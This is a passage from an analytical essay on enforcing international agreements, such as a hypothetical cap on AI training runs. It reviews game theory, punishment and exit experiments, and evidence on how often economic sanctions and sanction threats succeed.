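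Penalties that also hurt the punisher have another weakness. After a breach, both sides would gain by agreeing to skip the punishment. Under grim trigger, one breach of the training cap by B should lead to mutual breach forever. But B can propose going back to the cap, and with the payoffs used earlier, A gains by agreeing because it would get 3 in every period instead of 1. If B expects A to agree, B does better by cheating. At δ = 0.9, getting 5 once and 3 in every later period is worth 32, compared with 30 for never cheating.

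Eaton and Engers find this weakness in a version of their model where A imposes sanctions on dates fixed in advance. Whenever such a date arrives, both sides would rather postpone the sanctions. Game theorists call an agreement renegotiation-proof if the two sides would not agree to put off its punishments when they come due.

One solution is a punishment that A would rather carry out than cancel. Suppose A forgives B only after B keeps the cap for one period while A exceeds it, as happens under tit for tat when B returns to compliance. A gets 5 in that period, so it has no reason to waive the penalty. B gets 0, but it would still rather accept this than stay in breach, as the earlier figures for tit for tat showed. In total, B gets 29.3 by breaching and then accepting the penalty, slightly less than the 30 it would have got by complying throughout.

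This works badly when the breach causes shared harm, because A's own oversized run would add to the danger. A would do better to demand financial compensation, for instance as a condition of lifting the embargo.

### Substitutes, rescuers and withdrawal

The s in the compliance condition is B's loss from the penalty after B has adjusted to it. If a friendly country replaces 60 per cent of B's lost trade, a penalty of 10 shrinks to 4. With q = 0.8 and r = 0.9, the left side of the condition is then 2.8, and B refuses. Writers on sanctions call such countries "black knights". Iacoviello mentions the Soviet Union's support for Cuba and, after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, trade through China, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates.

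Slow escalation also helps the target, since it can use the time to find new suppliers. When the League of Nations imposed sanctions on Italy for invading Ethiopia in 1935, it proceeded gradually and left out oil, and Mussolini's government pushed for self-sufficiency. Iacoviello gives a similar account of the measures that Western states added step by step after Russia seized Crimea in 2014. In 2011 and 2012, by contrast, the United States and the European Union targeted payments to Iran's central bank instead of individual oil shipments, which made it hard for Iran to replace lost business even where other countries were willing to trade.

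B can also escape some penalties by leaving the agreement. The Kyoto Protocol set emission targets for the years 2008 to 2012. A country that missed its target had to make up the excess in the following period, plus another 30 per cent, and could not sell emission allowances in the meantime. Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6 per cent below their 1990 level, but they had risen. It gave notice of withdrawal in December 2011, and the withdrawal took effect a year later, about two weeks before the period ended. Canada took on no target for the next period, so there was nothing to deduct the excess from.

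The penalty may not have been Canada's main reason for leaving, since meeting the target was itself expensive. But it could not have kept Canada in the treaty, because it consisted of heavier duties under that same treaty, which Canada was free to quit.

With the numbers from the first row of the table, B gets −4 on average if it stays in the agreement and persists, and −1 if it complies. If it leaves and loses only 3 in benefits, it keeps its gain of 4 and ends up with 1. Leaving is worse than complying only if B loses more than 5 by doing so. A treaty can make the loss that large by giving members benefits they would lose if they left, or by relying on penalties that still apply after a state leaves, such as trade restrictions.

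### Detecting the breach and stating the demand

B will expect a penalty only if it thinks A will notice the breach and then act on it. If B thinks each is 90 per cent likely, q is 0.81. If A notices only half of all violations, q falls to 0.45, and even with r = 0.9 the left side of the condition is 3.5, less than the gain of 4. Late detection has a similar effect. At δ = 0.9, a penalty of 10 that arrives two periods after the gain is worth 8.1 to B when it decides. If B is a government with δ = 0.6, the same penalty is worth only 3.6, so B would break the agreement even if the penalty were certain.

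False alarms lower r, because B may be punished even when it complies. They can also set off a spiral in which each side retaliates for something the other did not do. Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, says this is a problem for tit for tat in arms control and trade, where violations are often uncertain. He recommends requiring stronger evidence before punishing and making the penalty heavier to compensate. This is politically difficult, because a leader who waits for better evidence can be accused of ignoring violations.

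B also needs to know what would end the penalty. If A says only that B must "behave responsibly", B cannot tell when it has done enough and has little reason to expect relief. A large demand raises g because B gives up more by meeting it. A demand for a change of government would require B's leaders to accept what they fear most.

Coalitions can find it hard to keep their demands flexible. Drezner (2000), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions*, describes how governments united against Iraq in 1990 on the principle that it had violated Kuwait's sovereignty. When Iraq offered to leave all of Kuwait except two islands, the coalition could not accept without abandoning that principle. But Drezner also tested for a general pattern and found no sign that appeals to sovereignty made sanctions last longer.

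### Why rivals concede less

Heavier sanctions do not always produce larger concessions, and *The Sanctions Paradox* (Drezner 1999) opens with two cases that show this. In August 1990 the United Nations imposed sanctions that cost Iraq about half of its pre-war national product, and Iraq gave up no Kuwaiti territory in response. A year later the United States withheld $10 billion in loan guarantees from Israel to make it stop building new settlements in the occupied territories. Prime Minister Yitzhak Shamir refused, but he lost the June 1992 election, and his successor, Yitzhak Rabin, accepted the American terms that August.

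His explanation is that both sides consider future conflict as well as immediate losses. A target that gives in to a rival loses whatever it concedes, and also expects the rival to use the concession, or the target's new reputation for yielding, in the next dispute. It has less reason to fear this from an ally. In the compliance condition, the expected future loss adds to g, the target's gain from persisting. If B thinks that yielding to A would make it lose another 4 in later disputes, g rises from 4 to 8, and a threat worth 7 no longer works.

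The expectation of conflict also affects A, making it more willing to accept a deadlock that hurts its rival. Drezner therefore predicts that states will readily impose sanctions on rivals but win few concessions. They will threaten allies only when the sanctions would cost the ally much more than they cost the state imposing them, and will then usually succeed. *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion* (Drezner, 1998) tests these predictions statistically and reports strong support.

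The first two cases are weaker evidence because the demands differed greatly and Israeli voters replaced the government that had refused. Pauly's explanation fits postwar Iraq about as well as Drezner's. Iraq and the United States expected further conflict, but Iraq also doubted that compliance would bring relief, and either belief would make a government hold out. The two beliefs call for different responses, because the coercer can strengthen its assurance of relief during a single dispute but may need decades to persuade a rival that there will be no further disputes.

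### When enforcers leave the cost to one another

Suppose ten states would each gain 3 if B complied, but whichever state imposed an effective embargo would lose 5. Together they would gain 30, but no single state has a reason to act, and each may wait for another to do so. Downs notes that the incentive to punish falls as the number of members rises. The problem is worst for public goods such as clean air, because the members cannot exclude a violator from the benefits.

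Sharing the embargo with other states should hurt B more. In Drezner's 2000 article, which uses data on sanctions from 1914 to 1990, sanctions cost the target on average about 1 per cent of its national product when the leading state acted alone and 3.6 per cent when many states joined in. But earlier statistical studies had found that cooperation among the sanctioning states either made no difference to the outcome or was associated with worse results.

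Among the explanations Drezner considered, backsliding by governments fit the data. Coalitions without the backing of an international organisation obtained smaller concessions than states acting alone, while coalitions with such backing obtained larger ones. The data did not support the idea that coalitions form over the issues on which targets are least willing to yield, or that the bargain holding a coalition together leaves it unable to compromise. There was also little support for the idea that private smuggling undoes the damage sanctions do.

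The American grain embargo of 1980 shows how countries can backslide on a promise to support sanctions. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the other main grain exporters promised not to take advantage of the embargo. Within days the Soviet Union offered Argentina 25 per cent above the market price, and Argentina dropped out. Australia and Canada then increased their sales, and the Soviet Union imported a record 31 million tonnes that year. President Reagan lifted the embargo soon after taking office. A target that expects sanctions to collapse in this way has a good reason to wait rather than concede.

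An international organisation can help a coalition by paying the members who stand to lose most, as happened with Jordan and Turkey during the sanctions on Iraq. It also gives governments a regular place to reassure one another, and a reason to resist exporters at home, because leaving the coalition would damage the organisation too. When the damage to the target is held equal, however, Drezner's estimates put a broad coalition backed by an organisation only slightly ahead of a state acting alone, and a broad coalition without that backing far behind. He had only 24 cases with such backing. According to Iacoviello, more recent research finds that multilateral sanctions succeed significantly more often than unilateral ones, so Drezner's finding that informal coalitions do worse than a state acting alone may be wrong.

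A coalition can also weaken the assurance to B. Pauly distinguishes partners, who want less from the target than the leading state does and will accept that state's bargain, from spoilers, who want more and may go on punishing the target. He describes the surrender of Fort William Henry in 1757, when the French commander granted the British garrison a safe retreat but could not restrain his Native allies. They had come for the spoils of victory, and some of them attacked the departing column. A coalition enforcing the cap would need an agreed procedure for ending the embargo as well as for starting it.

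### Punishment or help?

Everything so far assumes that B breaks the agreement because it gains by doing so. The lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes dispute this in *The New Sovereignty* (1995), the best-known work of what Downs calls the managerial school. They hold that most treaty violations are not deliberate. A treaty may be ambiguous, a government may lack the money or staff to carry it out, or the required social and economic changes may take time. They therefore recommend settling disputes about meaning, providing technical and financial help, and making each state's conduct more visible to the others. They point out that treaty bodies rarely punish anyone.

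Even a credible threat is useless if the state cannot comply. The government would be punished whether or not it tried, like a target with no assurance that complying would spare it. The threat of a chip embargo, for example, would not help a government find data centres it had lost track of on its own territory.

Downs, who belongs to the enforcement school, accepts that some violations are of this kind but doubts that violations are generally so innocent. Negotiators may leave a clause vague because they could not agree, and a government may later claim confusion as an excuse. Capacity is also partly a choice, since a government decides how many inspectors to hire and how closely to supervise them. If violators receive aid, other states may conclude that compliance is not urgent. He adds that the rarity of punishment is weak evidence that threats are unnecessary, because a threat that works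 never has to be carried out. States settle many violations quietly, but they may do so because both sides know that a formal case would otherwise follow, much as defendants plead guilty to avoid a trial.

To get better evidence, Downs and two colleagues examined 50 multilateral environmental agreements that the United States had signed. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or only non-binding arbitration, five had vague provisions, and ten named specific sanctions, fines or domestic enforcement. They scored each agreement on how much its members had changed their behaviour since signing. The correlation between this score and the strength of enforcement was 0.74.

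The association is strong and fits the compliance condition, since a more demanding treaty gives its members a larger g and so needs a larger penalty. But it does not show that the penalties caused the change. Governments that already meant to make deep cuts may have wanted penalties to ensure that others did the same, and the score, which Downs calls a crude measure, also counts changes that would have occurred without the treaty. The figures do show that governments negotiating demanding agreements tend to want enforcement in them, which is hard to explain if they think it useless.

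The enforcement school does not recommend the harshest available penalty. Downs discusses the weak penalties of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the predecessor of the World Trade Organization. The politicians who designed it expected free trade to serve them well most of the time, but knew they might badly want to protect an industry in a severe recession. They could not specify those occasions in advance, and feared that a general escape clause would invite abuse. Moderate penalties discouraged routine cheating but let a government break the rules and accept the penalty when domestic pressure was extreme.

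### Can enforcement weaken voluntary compliance?

Another objection is that penalties may drive out the reasons states would have had to comply anyway. Scott and Stephan argue in *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion* that this can happen with international agreements. They start from studies of contracts between individuals, some of which suggest that coercive sanctions displace the parties' own means of keeping each other honest. They think states are similar enough to individuals for the comparison to be worth making.

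They mean coercion by third parties, such as international courts, binding arbitrators and domestic judges. An embargo that A imposes on B is closer to what they call self-enforcement. Their argument is therefore a warning against having a court enforce the cap without good reason, and has much less bearing on whether A should retaliate on its own. They do not oppose courts in general, since they hold that the best arrangement depends on an agreement's goals and context.

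If crowding out occurs, it should matter most when penalties are weak. Suppose B would comply without any threat because it would lose 1 more by breaking its word than it would gain, so g is −1. A tribunal then introduces a penalty, and B comes to see violation as acceptable as long as it takes the penalty, which raises g to 3. If the left side of the condition is only 2, B now breaks an agreement it would otherwise have kept. If the left side is 7, B still complies, but now because it fears the penalty.

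The environmental agreements Downs studied offer only an indirect test of whether enforcement crowds out good faith. If it usually did, agreements with stronger enforcement should have changed behaviour less, but they changed it more. However, the governments most committed to an agreement may also be the ones that ask for penalties, and their commitment could hide some crowding out. A proper test would compare agreements that place equal demands on similar states and differ only in who enforces them.

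## In experiments, do people cooperate more when they can punish or when they can leave?

Researchers can randomly assign volunteers playing for small sums to different kinds of enforcement, which they cannot do with states and treaties. *Partner choice versus punishment in human Prisoner's Dilemmas* (Barclay and Raihani, 2016) offers the most direct comparison. Volunteers played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could pay to punish a partner, and in some games they could also switch to a new one. People cooperated more when they could leave a bad partner. When they could not leave, they preferred punishing a cheat to withdrawing, although punishment did not make cheats cooperate more afterwards.

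Some of the extra cooperation when people could leave may have come from the sorting that Graser and colleagues found in their simulations, rather than from fear of losing a partner. A state with only one possible partner can still threaten to leave, but it can't benefit from sorting because it has no other partner to move to.

### Do stronger players punish more effectively?

Punishment might fail in such games because the punishers are too weak. Cleaner fish work in pairs, eating parasites off larger fish. The male is bigger than the female and chases her if she bites the fish they are cleaning. She then cooperates more and never retaliates.

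Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment*, looked for the same effect in people. They had 120 volunteers play 50-round games in pairs. If both players cooperated, each gained 1 unit, worth 6 pence. If one defected while the other cooperated, the defector gained 3 and the cooperator lost 2. If both defected, neither gained anything. Either player could then pay 1 unit to fine the other. A fine from a "weak" player took away 1 unit, and one from a "strong" player took away 4. Everyone played one game against a partner of equal strength and one against a partner of the other type.

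Fines did not increase cooperation in any pairing. Whether the partner had cooperated mattered far more. Players who had just defected switched to cooperation 48 per cent of the time if their partner had cooperated, and 10 per cent of the time if the partner had defected too. Weak defectors returned to cooperation 35 per cent of the time when a cooperating partner fined them and 43 per cent when the partner did not, which is not a clear difference. When both players were strong, the rate was 22 per cent with a fine and 71 per cent without one. Because players chose whom to fine, these comparisons may partly reflect differences between the defectors who were fined and those who were not.

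Defectors also retaliated against strong punishers. When a strong player fined a defector and then cooperated in the next round, the defector fined them back between a fifth and a quarter of the time. Nobody retaliated against a weak punisher. Bone and colleagues suggest that a fine which costs the target much more than the punisher may look like an attempt to get ahead, and so seem illegitimate.

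The compliance condition from the previous section suggests a simpler explanation. Defecting in this game gains a player 2 units, whatever the partner does. On average, punishment reduces that gain by the size of the fine multiplied by how much more likely a fine is after defecting than after cooperating. The table calculates this reduction from the rates that Bone and colleagues report, using the rate after defecting only for punishers who had cooperated themselves.

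| Pairing | Fine | Chance of a fine after defecting | Chance of a fine after cooperating | Average cost of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong player fines weak | 4 | 59% | 9% | 2.0 |
| Strong player fines strong | 4 | 39% | 5% | 1.4 |
| Weak player fines strong | 1 | 31% | 4% | 0.3 |
| Weak player fines weak | 1 | 25% | 3% | 0.2 |

Even in the harshest pairing, the fines only just cancelled the gain from defecting. If strong players had fined four out of five defections and never fined a cooperator, defecting would have cost 3.2, and punishment might have worked better. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how people use fines than of what a reliable penalty could achieve.

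The same team ran a follow-up with another 120 volunteers, *Power Asymmetries and Punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma with Variable Cooperative Investment* (2016). Players now chose how long to cooperate, from zero to five seconds, so a target could respond to a fine by cooperating a little more. A strong player's fine took away 6 units. Fines still had no effect on how much the target cooperated next, and they still provoked retaliation. But a weak player who cooperated for one second less than a strong partner gained 2 units and could expect to lose only about 2.1 in fines.

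In both experiments, players still cooperated more with partners who could hurt them. In the first, weak players cooperated in 77 per cent of rounds with a strong partner and 70 per cent with a weak one. Strong players did so in 84 and 78 per cent respectively. Bone and colleagues infer that the threat of a fine may work even if an actual fine does not. That fits Schelling's view that deterring is easier than compelling, since the threat had already failed to deter the players who defected.

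Volunteers could also sit out a round, which resembles suspension. In the first experiment they sat out 11 per cent of rounds, more often after their partner had fined them or defected. Some players evidently avoided further fines by withdrawing instead of cooperating, much as Canada avoided the Kyoto penalty. Sitting out was no better at reforming a partner. Bone and colleagues found that it seemed to make a defector less likely to cooperate again.

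### Punishing a partner who can leave

Punishing a partner who can leave may drive away someone worth keeping. *Motivations to reciprocate cooperation and punish defection* (Arai, Tooby and Cosmides, 2022) reports an online experiment on this with 519 people in the United States and 520 in Japan. One player receives 100 points and sends any share of them to a partner. The points sent are tripled, and the partner decides how much to send back. The first player can then give up 10 points to deduct 30 from the partner, or up to 50 points to deduct 150. Each participant played both roles. The researchers told half of them beforehand that they could change partners after two rounds, and the other half that they could not.

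Among those who could choose, a fine roughly tripled the odds of wanting a new partner, after controlling for how both sides had behaved. The effect was strongest among the 79 people who had been fair, sending back 40 per cent and leaving the two players almost equal. Of these, 73 per cent wanted to leave after a fine, compared with 33 per cent without one. Among the cheats, who had sent back 30 per cent or less and left their partner worse off, the effect was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

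People seem to take this risk into account. Participants who thought others could easily find new friends or groups spent fewer points on punishment and sent back more. The correlation with punishment was modest, and some other difference between participants could explain it. Telling participants that partners could switch did not change how much they punished. The stakes were also weak, because the partners were computer programs (which the participants did not know) and the points were never worth money.

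Martin and Cushman (2015) found that the harm a partner caused affects people's decision to punish more than their decision to leave, which depends almost entirely on what the partner intended. If governments behave the same way, an accidental breach that does great damage would bring sanctions but seldom end the treaty.

### Why life outside must be neither too good nor too bad

Laboratory sessions last an hour or two. To study longer periods, theorists simulate populations in which players copy whichever strategies earn more. With the payoffs used earlier, 3 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual breach, an option to leave that pays 2 can set off a cycle:

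1. Where most players cooperate, a cheat earns more than they do, so cheating spreads.
2. Once cheats mostly meet other cheats, they earn 1, and players who leave for 2 do better.
3. Once most players have left, few cheats remain, and cooperators who find each other earn 3. Cooperation spreads again.

The second step fails if the payoff from leaving is less than 1, and the third fails if it is more than 3. These are the limits Khodarinova and Webb found.

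The range of payoffs for leaving that supports cooperation can be narrower. In *Exit rights open complex pathways to cooperation*, Shen, Jusup and colleagues (2020) placed players on a grid where each dealt only with four neighbours. Mutual cooperation paid 1 and mutual defection 0. When leaving paid more than about 0.52, everyone left. When it paid zero or less, cheats took over unless the temptation to cheat was very small. In between, cooperators, cheats and leavers usually coexisted, and cooperators won outright only in a small part of the range. In a population where anyone could meet anyone, but only once, everyone ended up leaving, however little it paid. The option to leave helped there only if players met repeatedly or knew each other's reputations.

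Letting players return after leaving makes a large difference to cooperation. Chen, Zhou and Wang (2022), in *Evolutionary dynamics in repeated optional games*, simulated groups of three who paid into a common pot and could sit out any round. Cooperation reached about 94 per cent. A small payoff for sitting out was enough to achieve this, while a large one reduced cooperation. The most successful strategies responded to a defection by sitting out one round and defecting in another, in either order, and were cooperating again within three rounds. This is a temporary suspension, so it counts as coercion in the sense used here. Cooperation also stayed high when most attempts to leave failed, which suggests that a treaty could make withdrawal fairly difficult without losing the benefit of allowing it.

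The option to leave can also weaken commitments. In *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma* (2025), Song and Han let players agree to a commitment before a single game. Players were readier to commit when they could leave afterwards, but most then left instead of cooperating. Rewarding everyone who had committed and not defected encouraged some players to commit, leave and collect the reward. Rewarding only those who cooperated prevented this, although the looser rule left players better off overall when leaving was valuable and the reward budget was small. A treaty could apply the stricter rule by giving technology or aid only to members that meet their obligations, rather than to all that sign.

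Punishment and exit can also support each other. According to the review *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008), punishment emerges in models of this kind only if participation is voluntary. Leavers repeatedly displace cheaters, giving punishers new chances to establish themselves.

This assumes that those who leave do no harm to those who stay. *Non-participant externalities reshape the evolution of altruistic punishment* (Song, Shen and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption. In its model, the group multiplies its members' contributions and shares out the result. When leavers were harmless, punishers prevailed once the multiplier reached 2. When each leaver did damage to the common pot equal to one contribution, the multiplier had to exceed 3. At a multiplier of exactly 3, and with a generous payoff for leaving, this damage cut the share of time that punishers dominated from 86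 to 13 per cent, and nobody took part for most of the remaining time. A state that left the training cap and began a dangerous run of its own would also harm those who stayed.

### Is costly punishment rare outside the laboratory?

Guala (2012), in *Reciprocity, weak or strong?*, argues that punishment experiments have been over-interpreted. They may show that people are willing to pay to punish, but Guala finds no evidence that such punishment sustains cooperation in the small egalitarian societies that anthropologists study. Work by economic and social historians suggests that communities typically rely instead on institutions that coordinate punishment, make it less burdensome and give people a longer future together.

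Johnson (2012), in *The strategic logic of costly punishment necessitates natural field experiments*, replies that punishment should be rare if the threat works, because would-be cheats cooperate. Downs made the same point about treaties. But punishment would also be rare if nobody were willing to punish, so observation alone cannot distinguish the two cases. Johnson therefore calls for experiments in natural settings and cites one that supports the wide reading. Casari (2012), in *Weak reciprocity alone cannot explain peer punishment*, also considers the field evidence hard to interpret.

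Most experiments also differ from the field because they prevent the target of punishment from retaliating, as Dreber and Rand (2012) point out. The two experiments by Bone and colleagues allowed retaliation, and punishment did badly in both. In *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations*, Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach (2016) found that people in real settings do not punish larger violations more severely, whereas people in the laboratory do.

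In his response to commentators, *Strong reciprocity is real* (2012), Guala accepts that people have these motives to punish but maintains that nobody has shown that uncoordinated punishment works outside the laboratory. His argument does not rule out organised sanctions, and it is consistent with Drezner's finding that coalitions did better when an international organisation backed them.

### States and companies as players

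Leaving worked best in games where other partners were available. Those games resemble a company's choice among suppliers, or a customer's choice among AI developers, more than an arms treaty between two rival powers. Between two rivals, the threat of leaving deters cheating only under the condition derived earlier.

It is also hard to generalize from the poor record of fines to sanctions. Players in these games fined their partners anonymously, without stating a demand or promising to stop. A government can say what it wants, say what it will do in return, and escalate, whereas the players could only repeat a fine of fixed size. But a state's retaliation can do far more damage than the loss of a few pence. That may make weak states more cautious than the weak players were, but it also makes punishing a strong state riskier.

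Most of the experiments used pairs, but many treaties have more than two members. *When Punishment Pays* (2013) argues that punishment matters mainly in larger groups, because it can be aimed at one offender, whereas withdrawing cooperation hurts everyone. If one of ten states that had agreed to the training cap broke it, and the other nine responded by exceeding it too, they would endanger each other as well as the violator. A chip embargo would mainly hurt the violator, and the other nine could stay under the cap while the embargo lasted. The volunteers' behaviour gives some further support for choosing the embargo, since defectors seldom returned to cooperation when their partner had defected too.

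## How often have sanctions brought states back into compliance?

Governments have imposed economic sanctions on one another more than 1,500 times since 1950, often enough for researchers to estimate p, the chance that coercion succeeds. Their estimates range from 4 to 56 per cent. The researchers studied overlapping sets of disputes, and much of the difference comes from what they counted as a sanction and as a success.

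Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott published the first large collection of sanctions cases in 1985 and updated it in 1990. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, Pape (1997) re-examined every success they had claimed. The later TIES dataset, presented in *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945–2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi 2014), also includes threats that did not lead to sanctions. The largest collection is the Global Sanctions Database, described in *Economic Sanctions* (Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues 2024). Researchers usually call the state that threatens or imposes sanctions the sender.

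| Source | Cases | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hufbauer and co-authors | 115, from 1914 to 1990 | The sender largely got its way and sanctions helped | 34% |
| Pape | The same 115 | The target conceded and nothing explains it better than sanctions | 4% |
| TIES, strict definition | 1,412, from 1945 to 2005 | The target gave in, fully or partly | 27%, or 37.5% of cases with a known outcome |
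| TIES, broad definition | The same 1,412 | The target gave in or the two sides settled | 41%, or 56% of cases with a known outcome |
| Global Sanctions Database | 455 human-rights cases, from 1950 to 2023 | Full or partial success, going by official statements | About 40% |

### From forty successes to five

Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott graded each case from 1 to 4 on how far the sender achieved its aim, and again on how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two grades and counted 9 or more as a success, so a "somewhat successful" result with a "modest" contribution from sanctions was enough. According to Iacoviello, the success rate in their 2007 edition, which covers cases up to 2006, is still about one third.

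Pape counts sanctions as successful only if the target conceded a significant part of the demand, the threat or sanction came before the concession, and no other explanation for the concession is more credible. Of the 40 claimed successes, he attributes 18 to military force or foreign-backed coups, finds no meaningful concession in 8, classes 6 as commercial disputes, and considers 3 unclear.

Some of the errors he finds are obvious. In 1925 the League of Nations rejected economic sanctions against Greece and used a show of naval force to make it retreat. Rhodesia's white government withstood sanctions for ten years with little economic damage. It sought a settlement only after guerrillas had gained bases in Mozambique and more aid from the Soviet Union and China.

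The recount matters most for attempts to bring down a government. Hufbauer and his co-authors reported their highest success rate there, 52 per cent, based on 11 successes. Pape counts none of the 11 as a success for sanctions. He attributes nine to force or coups and one to a trade dispute. In the last case, South Africa combined economic pressure on Lesotho with commando raids.

Only five successes remain, and Pape considers three of them trivial. In those three, the Soviet Union released six British nationals accused of spying, Canada decided not to move its embassy in Israel to Jerusalem, and El Salvador agreed not to release three convicted murderers. In the other two, South Korea decided not to buy a plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel, and Nepal gave in to pressure from India.

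Pape gives three reasons states hold out. Nationalism makes people willing to suffer for what they see as the national interest. Governments find substitutes for the goods they lose. Rulers can also shift the burden to people without power, as in Rhodesia, where black incomes fell under sanctions while white living standards rose.

Elliott replied that the original study had asked whether sanctions contributed to a result, not whether they caused it. Pape defended his findings in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work* (1998). His figure is the better guide for a government that has no other means of pressure, but it is a low estimate. When a concession came long after sanctions began and soon after a military threat, he credits the threat unless the target's leaders said otherwise, even though sanctions may already have weakened the target.

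Pape's exclusion of commercial disputes also removes relevant cases, because many of the promises states enforce against one another are commercial. Restoring the six disputes would raise the number of successes only slightly, to nine at most, because he regards two of them as failures.

### Outcomes by objective

The Global Sanctions Database contains 1,547 cases and sorts them by the sender's stated aim. The most common is the defence of human rights, with 455 cases. About 40 per cent of these ended in full or partial success, 5 per cent in a negotiated settlement and 15 per cent in failure. The remaining 40 per cent or so are still in place.

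Counting only the cases that have ended gives a success rate of two thirds, which overstates how well sanctions work because a sender that is making no progress may leave its sanctions in force. About 5 per cent of the sanctions imposed in the 1950s still apply today. The classification also relies on public documents and senders' announcements, and a government that wants to drop an old policy has a reason to declare victory. Felbermayr and colleagues advise caution about such declarations when they come after many years.

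Sanctions meant to destabilise a government often failed, which agrees with Pape's recount. Among sanctions with aims unrelated to security, those meant to change a specific policy failed most often. Sanctions meant to prevent a war did better than those meant to end one, as Schelling's distinction between deterrence and compellence would suggest.

### Threats that senders never had to carry out

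Suppose a sender threatens 100 governments with sanctions, and 50 of them would rather give in than suffer the sanctions. If all 100 believe the threat, those 50 give in at once, and the sender imposes sanctions only on the 50 that refuse. An observer who counts only imposed sanctions sees 50 failures and no successes, although the policy worked half the time. This selection problem affects most of the older research. Only 5 of the cases that Hufbauer and his co-authors collected ended at the threat stage, and they rated 4 of those as complete successes.

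Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, gathered 195 cases under American laws on trade barriers, labour standards and environmental protection. He chose these cases because the laws require officials to follow a set procedure before they impose sanctions, which leaves a public record even of threats that never led to sanctions. He counted a case as a success only if the target carried out what it had promised.

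| Subject of dispute | Successes when the case ended with a threat | Successes when the United States imposed sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Trade barriers | 40 of 71 (56%) | 5 of 15 (33%) |
| Labour standards | 15 of 26 (58%) | 0 of 7 |
| Environment | 35 of 38 (92%) | 20 of 38 (53%) |
| All | 90 of 135 (67%) | 25 of 60 (42%) |

Some imposed sanctions also worked quickly. In many of the environmental cases, the target changed its behaviour within days, once it saw that the United States was not bluffing.

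The gap between 67 and 42 per cent overstates how much better threats work than imposed sanctions. The 67 per cent excludes every threat that failed and led to sanctions, because those cases are counted under imposed sanctions. Of all 195 threats, 90 (46 per cent) succeeded before any sanction began, which is not much above the 42 per cent for imposed sanctions.

TIES covers many more countries and subjects. Of its 1,412 cases, 845 involved imposed sanctions and 567 never went beyond a threat. On the broad definition, 576 cases were successes, 262 of them before sanctions began and 314 afterwards. *Talking to the Hand* (Morgan and Kobayashi 2021) applies the strict definition to the 625 threats that had the necessary data. Targets gave in to 134 of these threats, or 21 per cent. Senders then imposed sanctions in 285 cases and succeeded in 93, or 33 per cent.

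Much of the apparent conflict between these results and Drezner's comes from the method of counting. His table excludes threats that led to sanctions. Excluding the 285 such threats from these results leaves 340, of which 134 (39 per cent) succeeded. This is again higher than the rate for imposed sanctions.

A government willing to carry out its threat should look at both stages together. In Morgan and Kobayashi's data, the target gave in at one stage or the other in 227 of 625 cases, or 36 per cent. In Drezner's American cases, it did so in 59 per cent. At 36 per cent, the aggrieved party in the earlier hypothetical examples should try to coerce the polluter, where it needed a 12.5 per cent chance of success. It should also try to coerce the late supplier if other sellers would still be available after a failed attempt, where it needed 25 per cent, but not if they would be gone, where it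 needed 50. At Pape's 4 per cent, it should leave in all three cases. These averages are only a starting point, because the chance in a particular dispute may be far from them.

The same data give an estimate of q, the chance that the target suffers the penalty if it persists. When a threat failed, senders carried it out 58 per cent of the time. In the earlier example, where the target would lose 10 from the penalty and gain 4 from the breach, a q of 0.58 is barely enough to make it comply, even if it is 90 per cent sure of relief.

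Morgan and Kobayashi also tested the reasoning behind the selection effect. If targets assess the sender before responding, a threat should work better when the issue matters more to the sender. They found the opposite, and concluded that senders and targets seem to pay little attention to each other. The way they measured importance may partly explain this result. They counted an issue as important to the sender if it concerned military action, territory or the supply of weapons, but all three are also on their list of issues important to the target. Threats may have failed in those cases because the target cared so much about the issue.

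No dataset can count the governments that expect sanctions and so never misbehave. The TIES dataset deliberately leaves out standing threats aimed at every state, since most states would never have done what was forbidden anyway. Drezner acknowledges that there may also be a bias in the other direction, because senders may not bother to threaten a government they expect to refuse.

A threat can be hard to distinguish from a sanction. *Success of economic sanctions threats* (Walentek, Broere and colleagues, 2021) counts the American dispute with Israel over settlements as a successful threat, although the United States had withheld loan guarantees.

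### Which sanctions end in compliance?

Sanctions can end because the target complies or because the sender gives up, and different conditions favour each. José Caetano and two co-authors analysed the two endings separately in 2023, using the Global Sanctions Database. Felbermayr and colleagues report that financial and military sanctions were more likely to bring compliance than trade sanctions. Targets that were politically volatile, democratic or relatively equal complied more often. Senders gave up more often when they used trade or travel sanctions, and when they aimed to protect human rights.

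However, a target state being a democracy is not a reliable sign that sanctions will work. Walentek and colleagues cite researchers who expect democracies to resist more, because citizens rally behind a government they elected.

There is clearer evidence that joint action works better than unilateral action. In TIES, 51 per cent of multilateral efforts succeeded on the strict definition, compared with 31 per cent of unilateral ones, excluding cases with no known outcome. Part of this difference may come from the kinds of issues on which governments can agree to act together. Pressing outsiders to cut trade with the target can also greatly increase the damage. Felbermayr and colleagues cite an estimate that Cuba lost more from the effect of American sanctions on its trade with other countries than from their direct effect.

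The evidence is mixed on whether sanctions work better when they would cost the target more. Walentek and colleagues found that threats worked better when the expected cost was higher. Among the eight cases in which the target lost at least 4.6 per cent of its national product, Pape found one clear success, Nepal, which had lost the least. Governments that fear heavy losses may give in before sanctions start, which could explain the difference. But eight cases are very few, and Walentek and colleagues found no sign that cost matters more for threats than for imposed sanctions.

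In Morgan and Kobayashi's data, threats succeeded more often when the sender stated clearly what the target had to change. Walentek and colleagues found that threats did better relative to imposed sanctions when the sender was a democracy or had close alliance ties with the target. They reason that an ally can judge the sender's resolve more accurately, and that elected leaders lose support at home if they back down.

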